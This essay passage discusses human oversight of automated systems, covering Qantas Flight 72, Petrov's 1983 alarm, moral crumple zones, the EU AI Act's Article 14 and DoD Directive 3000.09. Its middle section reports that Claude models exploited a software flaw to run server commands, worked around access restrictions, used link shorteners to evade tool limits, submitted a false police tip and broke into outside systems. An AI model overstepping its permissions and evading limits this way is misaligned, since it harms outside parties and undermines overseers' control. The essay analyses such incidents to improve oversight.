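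Pilots also helped protect the rest of the fleet before the corrected software was ready. On 27 December 2008, a data unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way, this time without a dive. Eight days later, Airbus issued a revised procedure telling crews how to switch off such a unit completely. According to the ATSB, it sent similar instructions to airlines flying the A340 while its engineers were still redesigning the algorithm. A company with no crews to instruct would have had to ground the aircraft or accept the risk.

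### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected none. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

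Some invented numbers show why doubting such an alarm can be sensible even if the sensors are good. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and a new warning system produces a false alarm on one night in 100. Even if it never misses a real attack, an alarm then means an attack only about 1 percent of the time:

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 percent

Programmers could have built this calculation into the system, along with a rule that ground radar must confirm any launch. But they couldn't have trained it on examples of nuclear attacks between the superpowers, because there have been none. Petrov had to rely on general knowledge about how such a war would begin.

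It is uncertain how much Petrov prevented. His job was only to report, and the several people between his report and a decision to retaliate might have doubted the alarm too. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues, who were career soldiers taught to follow orders, would have reported it as an attack. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who was on duty that night.

Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) draws a pessimistic conclusion from Petrov's story. He had 30 minutes, whereas many automated systems now decide in milliseconds, and the essay questions whether someone in his position today would still have the power to override the machine. It recommends involving varied experts throughout a system's design and use, and first asking whether to automate the task at all. The speed of these systems is a good reason not to rely on an overseer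 who has no time to act, and to build in time, where the situation allows, before any irreversible step.

### Rescues that leave little trace

Qantas Flight 72 has a detailed public record because people were badly hurt. Their injuries made it an accident under international rules and led to a three-year investigation. The same data unit on the same aircraft had sent similar false values in September 2006, but that flight ended without an upset, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm only after the injuries two years later. Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s.

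These cases suggest that records generally miss more successful rescues than harmful interventions. Suppose people make 100 successful rescues and 20 harmful interventions. If one rescue in ten and nine harmful interventions in ten reach the records, a researcher will find 10 rescues and 18 harms and wrongly conclude that intervening does more harm than good. Aviation and some other industries collect voluntary reports of near misses, which help engineers find hazards but can't give a reliable rate, because nobody knows how many near misses go unreported.

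An operator who takes over needlessly and arrives safely may believe they prevented a crash. Companies therefore need to replay successful interventions as carefully as failed ones, as Waymo did with its test drivers' takeovers.

### Eighty-one days after a false tip

Software agents leave logs, so reviewing their actions later should be easier than reviewing those of people in a cockpit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows that such review can still be slow. The company disclosed that its Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The models had also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and had used link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.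 Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form to say that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

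No detective followed a false lead, but that was because the tip was marked as spam, not because Anthropic reviewed it. If the tip had looked more convincing, police could have spent weeks on it, or questioned an innocent person, before anyone told them a machine had written it.

Anthropic had similar trouble finding older incidents. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff identified the transcripts from that case only in August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents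 and no others as serious, so it seems to have been thorough, but it came seven months after the January break-in.

People couldn't have watched all those runs live. At one minute per transcript, reviewing 481 million transcripts would take about 4,500 people a working year. Far fewer runs would have needed attention if the software had required approval only before submitting a form to an outside site. Fortune describes another case in which Claude submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before submitting them. Approval would not have been a sure safeguard, given how often the testers in Anthropic's own experiment approved dangerous commands. A hard block on submitting forms would have been more reliable and would have needed no reviewer.

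Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The training change may help future models, while cutting off access protected outside websites immediately. Somebody at Anthropic had the power to stop a whole class of activity without judging each action, and exercising that kind of live authority takes much less work than watching every run.

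### Taking the blame without having control

A person with live authority may also be there to answer for what happens. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for one way this can harm that person, and developed it in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues add that a faulty system may stay in use because everyone thinks the operator was the problem.

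The Tempe crash partly fits this description. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She bore some blame, but the company that had designed her task received no criminal penalty.

Removing the operator doesn't ensure that the right party is blamed for a failure. The people who designed, tested and approved the software may each have contributed only a little to it, which is a reason to hold the manufacturer liable, as Koopman proposes for driverless cars.

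Chiodo and colleagues also argue that arrangements that make a decision easier to explain tend to make responsibility harder to assign, and vice versa. If a machine proposes three routes and a person picks one, it's clear who chose, but not how the machine arrived at the three. If the person and the machine exchange questions and answers throughout, more of the reasoning is visible, but both have shaped the result. A company that wants a clear record of who decided may therefore prefer the role in which the person contributes least.

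### Oversight that people cannot carry out

Many governments have responded to concerns about algorithms by requiring human oversight. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may use their own discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input.

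Green found little evidence that people perform the oversight these policies describe. People follow wrong advice and overrule correct advice, as in the override studies. The policies can also do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision, while the vendor and the managers who bought the software escape scrutiny.

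Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and provide evidence that its staff can perform whatever oversight it plans. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. These requirements would have been hard to meet with the approval buttons discussed earlier, or with a safety driver on a 73rd lap.

The criticism is strongest for officials who review a stream of recommendations. It applies less to a captain who takes over an aircraft after its autopilot disconnects, because the captain doesn't have to spot one wrong answer among hundreds that look alike. Pilots also practise for emergencies and have full control when they take over. Whether a person can oversee a system effectively depends on the job, so Green asks for evidence about each one.

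### Nine purposes a person may serve

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Putting the two together creates new problems, including slow handovers and lapses of attention, as well as combining their strengths as the lists suggest. The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, but all want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

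They also want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do. The first two columns below follow their list of nine roles. The third covers whether training and testing could serve the same purpose.

| Role | What the person is for | Could training and testing replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correcting errors or bias, or adjusting a decision to unusual circumstances | Often, if the errors recur and labellers can recognise them |
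| Resilience | Keeping control, or stopping safely, when the system fails | Partly, through tested automatic fallbacks |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons that make a decision legitimate | Partly, if the system's real reasons can be shown |
| Dignitary | Respecting the dignity of those affected | No, if respect requires a person's attention |
| Accountability | Answering for the result | No, but a manufacturer or senior official can answer without operating anything |
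| Stand-in | Showing that something has been done, or representing human values | No, though the reassurance may be false anyway |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | A programmed delay could do it |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a job for a person | No, though labelling creates other jobs |
| Interface | Helping users deal with the system | Partly, but some users will still need a person |

An experiment that measures accuracy tests only the first role, improving decisions. A person who never improves a decision might still slow down a hasty process or explain the result to someone upset by it. But one person may be unable to fill several roles at once. An official told to clear cases quickly can't also slow the process down, and a person there to take the blame has a reason to approve whatever the machine recommends, because overriding it would be harder to defend.

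### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to do the following:

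- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

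Good training and testing alone can't satisfy Article 14, which calls for human oversight during use and the ability to override and stop the system. But it doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision or watch constantly. A well-tested policy, alerts for unusual behaviour and someone who can stop the system in time could plausibly be enough for many uses. The oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The requirements are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

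The EU's AI Act lists abilities that human overseers should have, but Green objects that people may not have them. Telling an overseer about automation bias doesn't remove it, and a stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't notice the problem. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate systems with human overseers.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in most high-risk uses. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates of December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Driverless cars come under separate EU vehicle law, so Article 14 doesn't bind their makers directly, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes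 new vehicle rules.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, though people often read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets conditions for building and using one.

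The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy, and show that it works as intended. The weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander has set. If it can't, it must break off the attack or prompt an operator for further input. Operators need training, clear information about the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before forces use them. Some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt.

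Training, testing and a way to switch the weapon off could therefore meet much of the directive. The required judgement can come from the commander who decides where and when to activate the weapon, knowing what it is likely to attack. How much judgement is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances, so a commander might decide about a single target or about everything in an area for an hour. The department can also rewrite the directive, because it is department policy and not an act of Congress. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

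### Whether people are owed a human decision

Some people object to automated decisions even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person should decide whether to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each death. On this view, someone killed by a machine is wronged even if they were the right target, because nobody considered whether they should die. A milder form of the argument applies to someone refused a loan or a job. They may want to describe their situation to a person who can understand it, make an exception, and be required to explain a refusal.

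Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are made by software alone. Where the exceptions for contracts and consent apply, they can still contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

A person in the process can also refuse to take part. In *Keep humans in the loop*, Mckernon and Shovelain argue that workers, managers and soldiers limit the harm an institution does because some of them object. They would therefore prefer remotely controlled military drones to fully autonomous ones, though they dislike both. This protection is weak, since armies and bureaucracies have often found enough people willing to do terrible things, but replacing everyone with copies of an obedient policy would remove it altogether.

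A nominal decision-maker gives the affected person very little. An official who handles 200 benefit claims in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If the official accepts the software's answer almost every time and can't see how it was reached, the claimant has received a machine's decision signed by a person. That may be worse than an openly automated decision, because the claimant may give up, thinking that someone considered their case. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better than a right to a human one.

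The reply holds for a person who decides in name only, but not for one who has time to read the file, can learn things that aren't in it and is free to decide otherwise. That person gives the claimant something even if they are no more accurate than the software. For many decisions, they don't have to act first. An agency can pay a wrongly refused benefit later, with compensation, so software could make the first decision as long as a real appeal follows quickly. A person killed by a weapon can't appeal, so any human decision owed to them has to come before the attack.

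The claim has much less force where a machine isn't judging anybody. A pedestrian near a delivery robot has a strong interest in not being hit, but no obvious interest in whether a person or a policy chooses the steering angle. If the robot hits them, they will want someone who has to explain what happened and pay for the injury. That person can be the company's director instead of an operator.
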